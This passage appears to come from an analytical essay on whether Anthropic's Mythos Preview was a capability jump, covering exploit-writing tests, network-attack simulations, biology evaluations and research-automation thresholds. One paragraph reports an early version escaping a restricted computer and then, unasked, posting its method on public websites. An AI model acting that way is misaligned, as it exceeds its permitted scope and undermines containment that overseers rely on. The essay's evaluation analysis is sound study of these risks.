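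Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At the earlier pace, two months would have added about 2.6 points and a rise of about 8 would have taken six months. The pace of 67 points a year probably reflects one large step more than a new trend. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was only 1 point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. The jump therefore hadn't spread to every new Claude model. Opus 4.7 didn't set a record, so its score can't show that the fastest progress had slowed again.

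The jump also looks smaller when compared with the whole industry. *How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of trend on Anthropic's index, which charts only Claude models. The post also uses Anthropic's published benchmarks to estimate a score of 160 to 162 on Epoch's public index. That score puts the model only one or two months ahead of the best models from all companies, with ranges from one month behind to four and a half months ahead.

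Both results can be right if part of Anthropic's jump was catching up with competitors. In that case, an evaluator who tracked only Claude models would have been much more surprised than one who tracked every developer.

### The hacking results

Mythos Preview improved most clearly at writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave it flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 had turned these flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in another 29.

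They also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, grading each crash from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (full control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once and no higher, while Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to combine such pieces into a complete attack.

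The change was narrower than the Firefox numbers suggest, because almost every successful run used the same two bugs. The hundreds of attempts were therefore closer to two separate tests. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Overall, it could exploit four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

On AISI's simulated network, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. The average number of steps completed rose more gradually, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had completed 28 steps in its best attempt, so scoring partial progress would have given some warning here.

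The simulation is easier than most real attacks because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The model also kept improving after that test. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint finished the network attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. A model can therefore cross a threshold between two versions with the same name, and an evaluator who tests only at launch would miss it.

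AISI separately tracks the length of hacking task that the best models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both performed well above that trend. AISI can't tell how far above, because Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt.

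Estimates of the size of the jump differ. *How good is Mythos?* pooled the public hacking tests available about a month after the announcement and put Mythos Preview less than one month ahead of trend, with GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. Epoch AI later estimated the jump at seven months. It could use two newer exploit-development tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which models were not yet close to the maximum score.

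The post's strongest evidence against a jump was an on-trend score on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws. Epoch suspects that this benchmark is essentially saturated, in which case it couldn't have shown a jump. The seven-month estimate is therefore better for exploit development, although its range is wide.

### What earlier general scores would have predicted

An evaluator in February 2026 might have known only Opus 4.6's results and the trend in the general index. Nobody has published item response slopes for the Firefox test or the simulated network, but the slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI (0.08 and 0.21) are a plausible range. They give these rough predictions:

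| Test | Opus 4.6 | Predicted from the old trend (+2.6 points) | Predicted from the actual index score (+8 points) | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps on the simulated network, out of 32 | 16 | 18 to 20 | 21 to 27 | 22 |
| Working Firefox exploits | About 1% | 1.0% to 1.4% | 1.5% to 4% | About 72% |

The 72% assumes that the 181 exploits came from the 250 trials that Anthropic describes in its system card.

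On the simulated network, the evaluator's prediction would have been two to four steps too low, entirely because the evaluator underestimated general progress. With the true index score, the prediction is about right. The forecasts for January 2026, including the one for Cybench, failed in the same way.

On the Firefox test, even the true index score would have led the evaluator to expect a success rate of 4% at most. The curve would need a slope of about 0.7 to fit the result, more than three times the slope for ARC-AGI. Such a steep curve is plausible for a test that depends on two bugs, because a model that learns to exploit them will suddenly pass nearly all of it. An evaluator can't tell from a general score where such a jump will occur. Partial credit doesn't always help either. On the five-tier crash test, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 had almost identical results, with no sign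 of progress towards tier 5.

### Whether Anthropic trained the model to hack

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these abilities, and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), written from outside the company, instead guesses that most of the gain came from explicit reinforcement learning on such skills, rather than from a research breakthrough or larger-scale pretraining.

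The public data are consistent with both accounts. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the industry in exploit-heavy hacking tests, but only one or two months ahead in general capability. The difference of five or six months, or about 7 points, would be the part of its lead that is specific to hacking. But the two ranges overlap, so the true difference could be close to zero. GPT-5.5 also finished AISI's simulated network in three of ten attempts. Two companies reaching that level at nearly the same time fits a shared cause such as better coding, but both could also have trained their models for it.

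The accounts may differ less than they seem to. Anthropic says that the improvements that help a model fix flaws also help it exploit them. A company that trains a model heavily to find and repair bugs could also make it good at attacks without intending to.

How models gain hacking ability affects who can expect a warning. A developer that deliberately trains a model on hacking knows about it months in advance, even if outsiders don't. If the ability follows from ordinary coding work, every leading developer's models will gain it, whether or not the developer wants them to, and the general capability score becomes a more useful warning.

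### Biology and AI research in the same model

Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at developing exploits, but its biology results improved less. Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked each protocol for 18 errors that would make the procedure fail. Biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5. The comparison is imprecise because each group had only 10 to 12 people and the time limits differed.

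On a virology test with images, the score rose from 48% to 57%. On a test of designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening, Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's help with catastrophic weapons on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic had decided to treat a 4 from at least a third of the experts as the warning sign for its higher biology threshold.

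Most of these abilities rose together, as expected if they share an underlying factor, but by very different amounts. One large release brought a demonstrated danger in cyber but only moderate progress in biology. Hacking may depend more on the shared factor, or scores on the exploit tests may rise more steeply with ability.

Greater hacking ability also made other risks worse. During testing, an early version of Mythos Preview broke out of a restricted computer when asked to, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In the system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low, citing incidents in cybersecurity tests.

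Anthropic's decision on automated research depended heavily on why progress had sped up, because a doubled pace counts towards its threshold only if automation caused it. On some choices of breakpoint, the measured pace had more than doubled, but Anthropic concluded that human research had caused the increase. It interviewed the people involved, who said that earlier models had given them no significant help. Outsiders can't easily check this because the company keeps the details of the research secret, though it gave external reviewers more information.

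Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company calculates that this would less than double the pace of progress, since research also needs computing power, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. This evidence concerns the models that come after Mythos Preview, because any AI help behind the jump to Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models.

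The threshold had also changed two months before. Until February 2026, a model crossed it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The new threshold is much harder to cross. None of the 18 staff surveyed about Opus 4.5 thought it crossed the old one, nor did any of the 16 surveyed about Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, one of 18 thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspects that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents. Still, models were getting closer to the old threshold when the company replaced it.

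Other revisions went the opposite way. Anthropic introduced a threshold for models with enough access and skill to carry out serious sabotage, and believes that several of its past models had already crossed it. The company also admits that its higher biology threshold, read literally, covers Mythos Preview and many other models, and it plans to reword that threshold. Differences between declarations made in 2025 and 2026 can therefore reflect changes in the definitions as well as in the models.
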